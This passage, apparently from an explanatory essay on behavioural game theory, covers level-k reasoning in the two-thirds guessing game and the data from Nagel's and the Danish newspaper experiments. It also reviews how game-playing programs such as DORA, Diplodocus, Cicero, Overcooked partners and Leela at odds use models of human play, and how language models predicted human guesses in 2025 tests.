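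The pattern makes sense if people stop reasoning at the limit of their own understanding or at the depth they expect of their opponents, whichever they reach first. The stronger students could already reason further than they expected their weaker opponents to, so extra understanding was of little use to them. The weaker students expected the stronger ones to reason further than they themselves could follow, and the tutorial helped them catch up.

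The tutorial probably didn't lower the numbers just by mentioning 11, since that should also have affected the stronger students when they faced weaker opponents. Students' beliefs about their opponents still mattered after the tutorial. On average, the stronger students named numbers 1.06 higher against weaker opponents than against their own group, and the weaker students named numbers 1.14 lower against stronger opponents than against their own group.

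The effect of the prize's size is hard to interpret for the same reason. Camerer and colleagues estimated τ to be at least twice as high in one version of the guessing game when it paid $4 per person per round instead of $1. People may think harder when there is more to win, or they may expect others to think harder. To separate these explanations, Alaoui and Penta raised the bonus for one player and had them play against a number someone else had chosen in an ordinary low-bonus game. They found that a significant share of people took other players' incentives into account.

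Predicting a player's guess requires knowing whether the player can't reason any further or chooses to stop. Players who can't go further will make much the same guess against anyone, while those who choose to stop will change their guess if they learn they are facing experts or a computer.

### Do the guesses really come from level-k reasoning?

In all of these experiments, researchers infer people's reasoning from their guesses, but several kinds of reasoning can lead to the same guess. A person might guess 33 because it is two-thirds of 50, because a third of 100 seemed about right, or because they misunderstood the rules and picked a number they liked. Even Crawford and his coauthors, who favour level-k models, acknowledge that a single guess reveals very little about the rule the player used to choose it.

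In *A Bayesian hierarchical model for inferring player strategy types*, Hahn, Goswami and Mela (2014) asked 106 American online workers to make six guesses each, without feedback, for values of p (the fraction of the average that players try to guess) from 0.3 to 1. A level-2 player who starts from 50 would guess 4.5 when p is 0.3, 12.5 when it is 0.5, 24.5 when it is 0.7 and 50 when it is 1. On a graph, these guesses lie on a curve that starts at zero and gets steeper as p rises.

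The same is true of any rule that works in steps, whatever number the player starts from and whatever mixture of lower levels they expect. The guess is always a sum of positive multiples of p, p², p³ and so on, so its graph starts at zero, rises, and never becomes less steep. The test therefore doesn't assume that everyone starts from 50.

Hahn and colleagues estimate that only about 26% of the players followed a rule of this kind. This is an upper estimate, because a person could produce such a curve by another method. Many players copied the example guesses from the instruction video for the two lowest values of p. Others seemed to add a fixed amount each time p went up, without allowing for the larger gap between 0.7 and 1. Their guesses rose with p, as level-k predicts, but there is no sign that they thought about what other people would do.

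This seriously challenges the idea that most people reason in levels, but there are good reasons to be cautious about the 26%. Only 34% of the workers solved a short algebra puzzle, and the copying suggests that many were looking for an easy way to finish. People in a classroom experiment may pay more attention.

The test is also unreliable for level-1 players, who may be among the most common types. A level-1 player multiplies the same starting number by each value of p, so their guesses form a perfectly straight line. A small error in one guess can bend the line slightly the wrong way, which makes it hard to tell statistically whether the player passes. For nearly a quarter of the players, the estimated probability of passing was between 40% and 60%.

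Other researchers have answered the objection by collecting more evidence from each person. Costa-Gomes and Crawford used two-person games in which the players had different multipliers. They classified 55 of 88 people but, as Hahn and colleagues point out, left the other 33 unclassified. In some experiments, researchers also track people's eye movements or record which hidden information they look up, to check whether they gather the facts their supposed level would require.

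Researchers can also ask people what they expect others to do. Gill and his coauthors did this for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, in which two players repeatedly choose whether to cooperate and each is tempted to betray the other. They compared the plan each person chose with the plans that person expected others to choose, and classified a substantial fraction of people as level 1 or level 2. People with greater cognitive ability or more experience tended to reason at higher levels. This is better evidence of reasoning about others than a single guess, though it comes from a different game.

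Someone who only wants to predict the average in another two-thirds game can ignore much of this dispute, because the average guess depends little on why people chose their numbers. The reasons matter more when the rules change. If p, the number the average is multiplied by, goes from 0.7 to 1, a level-2 player who starts from 50 will raise their guess from 24.5 to 50, while someone who adds a fixed amount each time may hardly change theirs.

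## Do the winners reason exactly one level beyond the crowd?

The best guess is always exactly one step beyond the average guess, because the rules multiply the average by p once. This would be true even if none of the players did any reasoning. The winner may be much less than one step beyond the typical player, though, and in a large contest also needs a lot of luck.

### The winning level

A player at level L who starts from 50 guesses 50 × p^L. If the average guess is m, the target is p × m. Setting these equal and solving for L gives

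winning level = 1 + ln(m/50) ÷ ln(p),

where ln is the natural logarithm. The part after the 1 is the level of the average guess itself. If everybody picked a number by rolling dice, for example, the average would be about 50 and the best guess would be 33.3, which is level 1. Whoever happened to roll a 33 would look like a level-1 reasoner.

One of the largest guessing games ever run drew 19,196 entrants through the website of the Danish newspaper Politiken. Their average guess was 32.4 (Øvlisen 2009, *Essays in Bounded Rationality and Strategic Interaction*). The table compares these entrants with Nagel's students and two of the groups that Camerer and colleagues collected, all playing with p = 2/3. Its last five columns show how far each guess would have missed the target.

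| Group | Average | Target | Winning level | Level 1 (33.3) | Level 2 (22.2) | Level 3 (14.8) | Level 4 (9.9) | Zero |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nagel's students | 36.7 | 24.5 | 1.8 | 8.8 | 2.3 | 9.7 | 14.6 | 24.5 |
| Danish contest | 32.4 | 21.6 | 2.1 | 11.7 | 0.6 | 6.8 | 11.7 | 21.6 |
| Earlier newspaper contests | 23.0 | 15.3 | 2.9 | 18.0 | 6.9 | 0.5 | 5.5 | 15.3 |
| Game theorists | 19.1 | 12.7 | 3.4 | 20.6 | 9.5 | 2.1 | 2.9 | 12.7 |

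Too much reasoning can hurt a player's guess as much as too little. In the Danish contest, a level-4 guess would have missed by the same distance as a level-1 guess. Among Nagel's students, level 4 would have done much worse than level 1, and zero would have done even worse.

The results varied somewhat within each group. The averages in Nagel's four sessions ran from 32.9 to 39.7, so the winning level ranged from 2.0 down to 1.6. The three earlier newspaper contests had averages between 19 and 25, so their targets ranged from about 13 to 17.

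### Beyond the average guess or beyond the typical player?

A few very high guesses can pull the average up, so one level beyond the average guess can be much less than one level beyond most people. Suppose 90% of a large crowd guesses 22.2 (level 2) and the other 10% guesses 100. The average is 30 and the target is 20, which is level 2.3, so the winner needs to go only about a quarter of a level beyond 90% of the crowd.

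The Poisson cognitive hierarchy model gives a similar result. When people take 1.5 steps of reasoning on average, it predicts an average guess of 33.5, about what a level-1 player would guess. The winning level is therefore 2, half a step beyond the average player.

To predict the target, you have to predict people's mistakes as well as their reasoning. In Denmark, about 8.4% of entrants made the mistake of choosing 66.7 or more. Without them, the average would have been 29.3 at most, and the target no higher than 19.5. A contestant who judged everybody else perfectly but assumed that nobody would make this mistake would have missed the target by at least two points.

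### How much of winning is luck?

Four people shared the Danish prize of 5,000 kroner (about $1,000) by guessing 21.6, when the exact target was 21.605. About 2,300 people, or 12% of the entrants, were within two points of the target, and all but four of them won nothing. They had either estimated the crowd's guesses fairly well or reached a similar number some other way.

No model of Danish readers could have reliably picked out the winning number. The guesses had a standard deviation of about 21, so the chance of who happened to enter moves the target by about

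(2/3) × 21 ÷ √19,196 = 0.1.

That is 20 times the winners' error. Even a contestant who knew exactly how the whole readership tends to guess would have needed luck to beat thousands of rivals.

Luck works differently in small groups. Nagel's sessions had only 15 to 18 people, so someone with a good forecast had few serious rivals. She found that about a quarter of the students, or roughly four per session, guessed in the range around level 2, where the best guess also lay. But the same calculation for 17 people gives an error of about 3 points, because one or two odd guesses can shift the average of a small class. Knowing how students usually play would therefore improve a person's chances a lot, but they still wouldn't win reliably.

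A contestant could estimate the target by trying the game on friends before entering. With 50 friends who guess like the other entrants, the estimate would typically be off by about 2 points, which is better than most people manage without help. But the friends have to resemble the crowd. Someone who prepared for the Danish contest by testing game theorists would probably have guessed about 9 points too low.

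### Better reasoners often guess too low

Øvlisen's follow-up lets us compare people's reasoning ability with their success at predicting a crowd. About a year after the first contest, he and his co-author Jean-Robert Tyran invited everybody back, and 7,635 people returned. They randomly assigned 1,520 of them to play against a computer that picked a number from 0 to 100 at random. Zero is the best choice in any two-player version, including this one, and these players didn't have to guess what another person was thinking.

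Only 175 people (12%) chose zero. In the original contest, they had guessed 18.8 on average, compared with 33.5 for those who failed the test. They had made few very high guesses, but they were hardly more likely than others to come close to the target. About 24% of them had been within five points of it, compared with 23% of all entrants, and 45% had guessed more than five points too low. (Øvlisen's percentages for this group add up to only 90, so they may be slightly off.) Many of them seem to have overestimated how well the other readers would reason.

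Politiken published an article explaining the game between the contest and the test, and some people may have learned the answer from it. The test therefore doesn't purely measure what people understood when they first played. Only two of the 175 had chosen zero in the original contest, so most of those who already understood the equilibrium knew not to play it.

Education was associated with better predictions. Øvlisen and Tyran matched about a third of the returning players to government records. In the first contest, people who had finished high school came about 3.8 points closer to the target than people who hadn't, after allowing for age, sex and income. When the game was repeated, the difference was 2.1 points and no longer statistically significant. Øvlisen suggests that education matters less once players have an earlier average to work from. But the second estimate uses only 535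 people, compared with 2,568 for the first, and the two estimates are close enough that the drop could easily be due to chance.

### What is a forecast worth?

The prize in a guessing game goes only to the closest player, so it is a poor measure of how much a good forecast usually helps. Camerer and colleagues measured this in other games, using what they call economic value:

economic value = expected payoff from best-responding to a model's forecast − average payoff that players actually earned.

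They also calculated how much someone could have earned by knowing exactly how often people chose each option. This is the most a player can earn without being able to predict each individual's choice.

The calculation covers five sets of experiments. Three used matrix games, in which a small table lists every possible payoff. One used games whose equilibrium requires players to randomise, and in the last, people decided whether to enter a market with limited room. Camerer and colleagues forecast each set using the average number of thinking steps estimated from the other four, so no forecast was based on the choices it was meant to predict. The units differ between sets, so the figures can be compared only within a row.

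| Games | Players actually earned | Largest possible gain | Gain from the cognitive hierarchy forecast | Gain from the equilibrium forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matrix games, first set | 195 | 48 | 13 | 5 |
| Matrix games, second set | 586 | 78 | 55 | 30 |
| Matrix games, third set | 264 | 42 | 22 | 15 |
| Games with a mixed equilibrium | 328 | 380 | 132 | −17 |
| Market entry | 118 | 58 | 10 | 2 |

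A person who relied on the cognitive hierarchy forecast would have made between 17% and 71% of the possible gain. Relying on the equilibrium forecast would have yielded 39% at best, and in one set the person would have earned less than the players did on their own.

The cognitive hierarchy forecast would have raised a player's earnings by only 7% to 9% in four of the five sets, but by 40% in the mixed-equilibrium games. These percentages depend partly on how the experimenters set the payoffs, since adding a fixed sum to everyone's earnings would make any percentage gain smaller. All the figures also come from choices people had already made. Nobody used the forecasts against live opponents, who might have noticed and changed their play.

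A similar forecast would have done very well in the Danish contest. In 2004, before the contest, Camerer and colleagues recommended assuming 1.5 thinking steps for a new game. This gives a predicted target of 22.3, which would have missed by 0.7 and beaten at least 88% of the entrants, though it would have won no money. The same forecast would have missed by 7 points in the earlier newspaper contests and by almost 10 among the game theorists, so it works only if the crowd is fairly ordinary.

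### What happens when people play again?

Guesses fall quickly when the same people play several rounds and see the results. The table covers Nagel's four sessions with p = 2/3. Its steps start from the previous round's average instead of 50, so one step means guessing about two-thirds of that average.

| Round | Session averages | One step | Two steps | Three steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 20.2 to 28.6 | 21% | 31% | 12% |
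| 3 | 10.0 to 20.2 | 16% | 46% | 18% |
| 4 | 3.2 to 16.7 | 10% | 48% | 25% |

Two steps remained the most common depth throughout. The share of players taking three steps doubled between rounds 2 and 4, so some players may have begun to reason more deeply, but guesses fell mostly because players started from a lower average. Someone who takes two steps from an average of 36 guesses 16, while two steps from an average of 9 lead to a guess of 4.

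Taking two steps from the last average, which means multiplying it by 4/9, predicts the targets fairly well. Across the 12 later rounds in these sessions, that guess would have missed the target by an average of 1.8 points and never by more than 3.3. But the rule would have given a player less and less of an advantage, because by round 4 almost half the class was guessing about the same number.

The repeat of the Danish contest followed the rule almost exactly. Its 1,625 players knew that the first average had been 32.4 and the first target 21.6. Their new average was 21.66, as if the crowd had aimed for the old target. Multiplying the first average by 4/9 gives 14.40, close to the new target of 14.44. The winning guess of 14.451 was even closer to that target.

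The typical player was much harder to beat the second time, as the share of guesses within five points of the target doubled from 23% to 46%. Players could click on a chart of everyone's first guesses, and those who did came about 4.5 points closer to the target than those who didn't. The chart may have helped them, or the people who looked may have been more interested in winning.

Individuals were less predictable than the crowd. Only about a quarter of the players in the repeat contest reasoned the same number of steps as before, counting from 50 in the first contest and from the first contest's average in the second. Knowing how many steps a person took the first time would therefore have been of limited use in predicting their next guess.

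### How players adjust

Nagel thought players were learning from their own mistakes rather than by reasoning further each round. Suppose the average in one round is 36 and a player guesses 30 in the next, which is 83% of it. If the new average is 24, the target is 16, and the player should have guessed 44% of the old average. Her theory predicts that the player will now choose less than 83% of the latest average, which means a guess below 20. A player who had guessed too low would choose a larger fraction than before.

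Excluding players who had just won, about 73% of the changes went in the direction this theory predicts. If players had simply become more aggressive each time, most of the fractions would have gone down regardless of what had happened before, but only 58% did. The theory predicts the direction of a player's next adjustment but not its size, so it helps only modestly in trying to hit the target.

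A few players can also upset a settled pattern. In one session with p = 1/2, the average fell from 33.2 to 3.8 over three rounds and then jumped to 13.0 in the last. Some very high guesses raised the target to 6.5, so the half of the class that guessed 0.57 or less was too low, even though these players had learned most fully where the game was heading. In the sessions with p = 4/3, some players told Nagel that they had deliberately tried to move the average.

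Camerer, Ho and Chong, in *Behavioural Game Theory*, tested more detailed models of learning on another repeated guessing game, in which half the players were choosing numbers from 1 to 10 by the fifth round. The best models predicted a player's exact next number about 8% of the time, compared with 1% for a random guess. A model in which people repeat choices that have won before predicted far slower learning than actually occurred, because most players had no winning choice to repeat. People evidently also learn from what they would have earned by choosing differently.

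### Experienced players against newcomers

Everybody in the Danish repeat had played before, as had everybody in the later rounds of Nagel's sessions. An experienced player who joins a group of newcomers has to ignore the recent numbers and guess based on how beginners play. One of Nagel's groups finished with an average of 8.7, so a player from that group who continued as before would next guess about 4. In a new class with a target of 24.5, that guess would miss by more than 20 points and lose to a level-1 beginner.

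In a mixed group, experienced players also have to allow for each other. Suppose they make up a share s of a large group, the newcomers' average is m, and all the experienced players correctly predict the target and choose it. Their guess g must then satisfy

g = p × [(1 − s) × m + s × g], which gives g = p(1 − s)m ÷ (1 − ps).

If the newcomers guess like Nagel's students, g is close to 24.5 when there are hardly any experienced players, 18.4 when they are half the group, and 6.1 when they are 90% of it. To choose well, experienced players need to know how newcomers guess, how many newcomers there are, and whether the other experienced players have worked this out too. If they all guess g, they have to share the prize.

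Some people seem to anticipate learning in others. Camerer and colleagues found that their models underestimated how fast guesses fell. The models fit substantially better when they included players who know the others are learning and "shoot ahead" of them by choosing lower numbers. The better fit is indirect evidence that such players exist, and it doesn't measure how much more often they win.

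## In which games does a strong player need a model of real people?

Other players' mistakes help an equilibrium player in two-player poker but hurt one in the guessing game. They can also hurt an equilibrium player in other games where players share interests or where there are more than two players.

Carroll, Shah and colleagues (2019), in *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination*, show this with two small games. In the competitive game, the program chooses the option that guarantees it at least 3 points, and it gets 7 because its opponent plays carelessly. In the cooperative game, both players get the same payoff. The program chooses the option that leads to 8 points each if its partner chooses well, but the partner chooses badly and they each get 1.

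### The Lemonade Stand Game

People can also lower each other's earnings without making a mistake. In the Lemonade Stand Game, three players each choose one of 12 spots around a circular island, arranged like the hours on a clock. Customers go to the nearest stand. Each player earns the distance to the next stand clockwise plus the distance to the next one anticlockwise, in dollars. For example, stands at 3, 6 and 10 o'clock earn $8, $7 and $9. The total is always $24, and two players who choose the same spot get $6 each.

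Standing four hours apart is an equilibrium, because each player earns $8 and nobody can earn more by moving. But several arrangements have this spacing. Suppose one player calculates the equilibrium 12-4-8 and stands at 12, another finds 1-5-9 and stands at 1, and the third finds 2-6-10 and stands at 2. The player at 1 earns $2, the lowest possible amount, and the others earn $11 each. Better calculation wouldn't have helped, because the rules don't favour any one of these arrangements over the others.

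A player can still guarantee an average of at least $6 by choosing a spot at random, but an equal split would give each player $8. If two players stand directly opposite each other, the third earns $6 and they share the other $18. To earn more than $8, a player therefore needs to predict where a potential partner will stand.

*The Lemonade Stand Game Competition* (Zinkevich, Bowling and Wunder, 2011) describes two contests between programs from research teams. In an earlier trial, a program that never moved beat various sophisticated ones, presumably because other programs could so easily stand opposite it. Two players stood opposite each other in 67.6% of rounds in the first contest and 96.7% in the second, compared with 22.9% for random choices. No humans took part, so the contests show only that programs can learn to coordinate with programs that other people designed.

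### Diplomacy without human data

The board game Diplomacy poses the same problem on a much larger scale, and researchers have tested programs against people in it. Seven players compete for 34 supply centres on a map of Europe, and anyone who controls 18 wins. They write their orders in secret and reveal them at the same time. A unit can support another player's attack, so two players who cooperate can defeat a third whom neither could defeat alone. In the "no-press" version, players can't talk and have to signal their intentions through their moves.

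If nobody wins outright, each player's score is

(own centres)² ÷ (sum of every player's centres squared).

If a game ends with players holding 12, 10, 6, 4 and 2 centres, for example, the leader scores 144/300, or 48%. Seven equally good players would average 14.3%.

Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch*, trained a program called DORA entirely through self-play. In a two-player version of the game, it averaged 87% over 26 games against top human players, who could practise against it as much as they liked beforehand. Its average was 78% after a correction for luck. DORA calculated well enough to beat people, although it was far from an exact equilibrium. A program trained specifically to exploit it won at least 85% of games.

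In the seven-player game, by contrast, a single DORA scored only 11% against six copies of SearchBot, an earlier program that had learned from human games. A single SearchBot scored 1.1% against six DORAs, so weakness alone doesn't explain DORA's low score. When two DORAs were trained separately, one copy of either scored only 3% to 8% against six copies of the other.

Bakhtin and colleagues think each training run settled into a different equilibrium. A unit's support counts only if it exactly matches the order given to the unit it supports. Two allies might do equally well by attacking from the north or from the south, but a program trained only with allies that attack from the north will support the wrong move when its ally attacks from the south.

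### A penalty for departing from human play

The same research group then developed Diplodocus, which Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning*, designed to stay close to human conventions. They first trained a neural network to imitate people from records of their games. For each possible action a, this network gives τ(a), the probability that a person would choose it. In the program's planning, each player then looks for the strategy π that maximises

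expected score − λ × D,

where D = the sum over all actions of π(a) × ln(π(a) ÷ τ(a)).

D is known as the Kullback–Leibler divergence. It is zero if the strategy matches the prediction of human play, and it grows as the strategy shifts toward actions that people rarely choose. The number λ (lambda) sets how heavily this counts. If the other players' strategies stay fixed, the best strategy chooses each action with a probability proportional to

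τ(a) × e^(Q(a)/λ),

where Q(a) is the action's expected score.

Suppose people choose order A 90% of the time and order B 10% of the time, but B would add 10 percentage points to the score. With λ = 1, the player chooses B 11% of the time, about as often as people do. That share rises to 23% with λ = 0.1 and to more than 99.9% with λ = 0.01. If A and B are equally good, however, the player chooses A 90% of the time whatever λ is. The penalty therefore matters most when calculation can't choose between two conventions, because it favours the one that people use.

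Diplodocus has no measure of how closely a particular person will follow the imitation network, so while planning it draws λ for each player at random from values between 0.0001 and 0.1. It usually chooses its own move with the lowest value. This models the other players as somewhat human while Diplodocus itself plays as strongly as it can. Restricted Nash response, from the poker research, also allows for opponents who depart from the model, but it plans for them to do whatever hurts the program most, while Diplodocus plans for them to do what helps themselves.

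### The Diplodocus tournament

Bakhtin and colleagues tested four programs in 200 games with 62 people, from beginners to experts. Each game had one program and six people, all anonymous. The people knew that one player was a program, but not which one. They received an hourly wage instead of prizes, to discourage collusion.

The programs included DORA and BRBot. BRBot had learned a best response to the imitation network, without allowing for people who play better than the network predicts. The two versions of Diplodocus used different values of λ in training. The ranks in the table are among the 43 participants who played at least five games, and are based on Elo ratings, which adjust for opponents' strength.

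| Program | What it expects of the other players | Average score | Standard error | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diplodocus-High | Human-like play, with some improvement | 27% | 4 | 1 |
| Diplodocus-Low | Human-like play, with some improvement | 26% | 4 | 3 |
| BRBot | Exactly what the imitation network predicts | 23% | 4 | 6 |
| DORA | Play like its own | 13% | 3 | 32 |

The scores in each game add up to 100%, so the people must have averaged about 13%. So DORA did about as well as an ordinary participant, and Diplodocus did twice as well. The gap between Diplodocus-High and DORA is almost three standard errors, which is good evidence that knowing how people play helps a lot in this game.

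It is less clear that Diplodocus's more careful model was better than BRBot's simple one, since the four-point gap is less than one standard error of the difference. Bakhtin and colleagues acknowledge this, and they also acknowledge that the results don't prove Diplodocus is better than the best humans. A contractor also ended many of the first 80 or so games too early. In a larger test against a mixture of other programs, both versions of Diplodocus scored 28% or 29%, compared with 18% for BRBot and 13% for DORA. A program that started from human play, then trained through unrestricted self-play, scored only 15%, so human data seems to help much less if later training doesn't keep the program's play close to it.

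Some of Diplodocus's advantage over DORA probably came from being a more useful ally rather than from exploiting people's mistakes. Three experts reviewed the games without knowing which program was which, and each picked a version of Diplodocus as the player they would most like to cooperate with.

### Cicero

Cicero played the full version of Diplomacy, in which players negotiate privately between turns. In *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy* (2022), Bakhtin, Brown and colleagues trained its language model on about 12.9 million messages from 40,408 human games. Cicero first predicts everyone's orders from the board and the conversations. It then plans its own orders, using a strategy that was penalized in training for departing from human play. For each message, it selects an intended action for itself and one for the recipient, and the language model writes text to match. Filters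 remove messages that make no sense or would give away too much.

Between August and October 2022, Cicero played 40 games in an anonymous online league and sent 5,277 messages. Its average score was more than double the human players' average, and it ranked in the top 10% of participants who played more than one game.

This result can't show how much the human model helped, because no version of Cicero without one played in the league. Without one, Cicero could hardly have negotiated, since self-play alone doesn't teach a program English. It is also unclear how much of Cicero's success came from talking. *More Victories, Less Cooperation* (2024) confirms that Cicero wins most of its games but concludes that it hasn't mastered communication and persuasion.

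### Cooking with a partner

Diplomacy mixes cooperation with competition, which makes it hard to tell whether a program is a good partner or a dangerous rival. Carroll and colleagues used a purely cooperative game based on the video game *Overcooked*. Two cooks put onions in a pot, wait for the soup to cook, pour it into a dish and deliver it. Both earn 20 points for each soup.

For each of five kitchens, the researchers recorded about 16 games between pairs of people and trained a network to imitate the players. They then trained a program to work well with this imitation. For comparison, they trained one program through self-play and another within a group of programs that learned together. Sixty people recruited online each played all five kitchens with one type of partner.

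Teams with the program trained on the human model scored highest in three kitchens and about the same as the better alternative in the other two. The overall difference was statistically significant. In some kitchens, these teams also scored higher than two people playing together.

The programs without human data had learned rigid routines. In one kitchen, the self-play program used only the top pot and stood waiting for soup from it while its human partner filled the bottom one. In another, the cooks had to move around a ring, and the programs acted as if everyone would go in the same direction. They kept bumping into their human partners until the humans gave way.

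The advantage was smaller with real people than with simulated ones. Carroll and colleagues suspect this was because people learned to work around the programs, for example by staying out of a corner that the programs kept carrying soup through. A partner who adapts in this way makes up for some of a program's ignorance, whereas an exploitative poker player is threatened when its opponent adapts.

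A poor model can also be worse than none. Carroll and colleagues tried a program that planned its moves around predictions of its partner's. In simulation, it did well only when the predictions came from an exact copy of that partner. With a model trained on other people's games, it could get stuck in a loop. *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (2023) later compared the imitation networks with the recorded games and found that the networks didn't cover the full range of human behaviour.

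The human data may have helped partly by exposing the program to more varied partners. Carroll and colleagues thought this was unlikely to be the whole explanation, because training within a group should also provide variety but didn't solve the problem. Later methods provide much more variety. Fictitious Co-Play, described in *Learning to Cooperate with Humans using Generative Agents* (2024), trains a program with many self-play partners, including copies saved early in training when they were still unskilled. Bakhtin and colleagues wrote in their Diplodocus paper that methods without human data had achieved some success in simple settings but had not yet proved competitive with people in large cooperative ones.

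### Chess without a knight

A model of people can matter even in a two-player zero-sum game, if the position is already lost. A chess program that starts without one of its knights would almost certainly lose to a perfect opponent. If so, every move loses against perfect play, and no strategy is exploitable because the result can't get worse. Equilibrium reasoning therefore gives the program no reason to prefer a move that is hard to answer over one that loses easily. The program can win only if its opponent makes a mistake, so it needs some idea of which mistakes are likely.

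The developers of the open-source chess engine Leela Chess Zero have built versions that play at such "odds". These versions use a setting called contempt, which treats the opponent as the weaker player. The grandmaster Matthew Sadler explains that keeping up the tension matters much more at odds than playing the best moves. The program often has to make its position even worse, perhaps by sacrificing more pawns, to create winning chances.

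Searching deeper doesn't always help. In the forum discussion *GM Joel Benjamin vs Leela Knight Odds Classical match*, a team member explained that they treat the opponent as an engine simulating a grandmaster in a fairly fast game. In their tests, the knight-odds version did best when it examined about 20,000 positions per move, which takes roughly a second. The queen-odds version examines only 800. A deeper search would presumably find the answer to every trap and so discard traps that would have worked on a person.

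The table shows results against strong players. Time limits give the minutes each player starts with and the seconds added after every move.

| Opponent | What Leela gave up | Time limit | Leela's result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grandmaster Awonder Liang | Knight | 3 min + 2 s | 8 points from 10 games |
| Awonder Liang | Knight | Other time limits | 1.5 points from 4 games |
| Anonymous grandmaster | Knight | 20 min + 5 s | 5.5 points from 10 games |
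| Grandmaster Joel Benjamin | Knight | Classical, the slowest format | Lost the eight-game match |
| Several international masters and a grandmaster | Queen, in return for a knight | At most 3 min, or less with added seconds | Over 86% after 300 games |

Liang's scores come from Leela Chess Zero's *Leela vs GM Joel Benjamin* (2025), which concludes that even strong players need longer time limits to stay competitive at knight odds. Before Liang's match, lkaufman (2024) wrote in *GM Awonder Liang vs Leela Knight Odds Rapid match* that nobody had yet achieved a level score against this version, though the anonymous grandmaster came close. The queen-for-knight figure is from Leela Chess Zero's *Leela odds challenges on Lichess queen for knight double knight odds* (2026). These results fit the idea that Leela benefits from errors that people make under time pressure but avoid when they have longer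 to think. But the slower matches were short and involved only a few players.

The Benjamin match is weak evidence that the assumed opponent matters. After a poor first day, the team decided they had underestimated how much a grandmaster would see with more time. They raised the search to 30,000 positions, and Leela won the rest of the match by one game, though the team acknowledged that this could have been luck. Leela also scored evenly when it gave up the knight on g1 but did worse when it gave up the one on b1.

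A strong player can keep losing at fast time limits even with practice. A contributor to the same discussion of the Benjamin match reported that one international master had lost 169 of his last 177 games at knight odds and won two.

Leela can overcome only a limited handicap. *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem* (2025) estimates that starting without a knight is about three times as large a handicap as starting without one particular pawn, and that starting without a queen is about eight times as large. *Update on playing with piece odds against Lc0 on Lichess* estimates that Leela's rating on the chess site Lichess, in games of moderate length, would be about 2250 if it started without its queen and its opponent started without a knight, but only 1800 if its opponent had a full set of pieces.

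Leela's model of its opponents is much cruder than Diplodocus's, consisting mostly of an assumption about how far ahead they can see. Most of Leela's strength must come from calculation, since a weak player who knew exactly which traps people fall into would still struggle to set them. The assumption guides how Leela uses that strength in a position where perfect play is hopeless.

### What better calculation can't provide

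Calculation can work out what follows from the rules and from a given set of expectations about other players. It can't supply those expectations when the rules allow several. A model of people adds something that better calculation can't if at least one of these conditions holds:

- Several arrangements would work equally well, and the player has to fit in with the one that other people use. This is the problem in the Lemonade Stand Game, Diplomacy and *Overcooked*.
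- Other people's mistakes can hurt a player who didn't expect them, as in cooperative games and the guessing game.
- The player needs more than perfect play can guarantee. A chess player who is a knight down needs this to avoid losing, and a matching-pennies player needs it to do better than break even.

Pluribus beat professionals at six-player poker without a model of them, so having more than two players doesn't by itself make such a model necessary. This is probably because poker players can't easily form alliances and a program has less need to fit in with the others. It is less clear how accurate a model has to be. About 16 recorded games per kitchen were enough to improve a cooking partner, but the planning program failed with a model built from similar data.

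## How well do current AI systems predict human players, and how do people play against them?

Language models, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, learn from human writing, some of which describes how people play guessing games. They might therefore predict human players without anyone training them to. In tests from 2025 and 2026, they did this moderately well at best.

A program can work out the equilibrium, imitate people's choices, or find the best reply to those choices, and the results are easy to misread because these abilities produce very different guesses. Against Nagel's students, who guessed 37 on average in the two-thirds game, a program that plays the equilibrium would guess 0, one that imitates people would make guesses scattered around 37, and one that finds the best reply would guess about 24.5, which is the only one of these approaches likely to win.

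A program that imitated people perfectly would win only a tenth of the time in a group of ten, because its guesses would follow the same pattern as everyone else's. The imitation could still be very useful for forecasting the winning number, but the program or its user would have to generate many guesses, say a thousand, then average them and multiply by two-thirds.

### Do language models expect too much of people?

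Alekseenko, Dagaev and colleagues (2025), in *Strategizing with AI*, had five language models play guessing games that people had played in earlier experiments. The researchers gave each model the rules and a description of its opponents, and told it that it had the same skills, knowledge and intelligence as those opponents. Each model answered 50 times in each of 16 settings.

The table covers the four large-group settings with a listed human average. The target is calculated from that average without the model's own number, which would change the target by at most slightly more than a point.

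| Opponents | Target | Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-4o | GPT-4o mini | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Llama 4 Maverick |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nagel's students, p = 1/2 | 13.5 | 12.7 | 20.4 | 19.6 | 9.2 | 2.0 |
| Nagel's students, p = 2/3 | 24.5 | 16.2 | 22.0 | 22.2 | 14.9 | 2.8 |
| First-year economics students, p = 2/3 | 19.5 | 20.6 | 26.1 | 23.7 | 23.3 | 15.9 |
| Game theory conference audiences, p = 2/3 | 12.7 | 15.3 | 20.5 | 21.6 | 7.4 | 0.7 |

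The models guessed below the human average in 18 of these 20 cases. Alekseenko and colleagues conclude that the models play in a more sophisticated way than people and expect more sophisticated opponents. But anyone trying to win should guess below the average, so doing so doesn't show that the models expected too much of people. Compared with the target, the models guessed too low in 11 cases and too high in nine.

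Llama 4 Maverick most clearly overestimated human players' reasoning. Its average guess was too low in all four settings, and it missed the target by almost 22 points in Nagel's two-thirds game. The two GPT models underestimated the conference audiences, guessing 8 or 9 points too high.

None of the models did much better than the simple rule of always guessing 22.2, the level-2 number, regardless of how the opponents were described. That rule would have missed the three targets with p = 2/3 by an average of 4.8 points. By the same measure, Claude Sonnet 4's average guesses missed by 4.0 points, and those of the other four models by 5.1 to 12.4.

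The prompt may have hurt the models' performance. It told each model that it was as skilled as its opponents, so a model might have tried to play like a typical student instead of trying to beat one. Just rewriting the prompt with synonyms raised GPT-4o mini's average guess against Nagel's students from 22.2 to 33.5, moving it from 2 points below the target to 9 above.

The models also did badly in the two-player version, which requires no prediction because zero is the best choice whatever the other player does. Against first-year students, their average guesses ranged from 18.7 to 26.0. The researchers had GPT-4o sort the models' 500 explanations from two-player games, and it found none that explained why zero is always the best choice.

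Some language models guess much higher. *Game-theory behaviour of large language models* describes agents that reasoned at levels 0 to 1, below the levels researchers had found in people. Alekseenko and colleagues also tested Llama models of five sizes against Nagel's students with p = 2/3. The smallest guessed 53.0 on average, far above the target of 24.5, and the largest guessed 17.7, well below it. A more capable model may therefore guess lower without predicting people any better.

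### Playing against recorded human guesses

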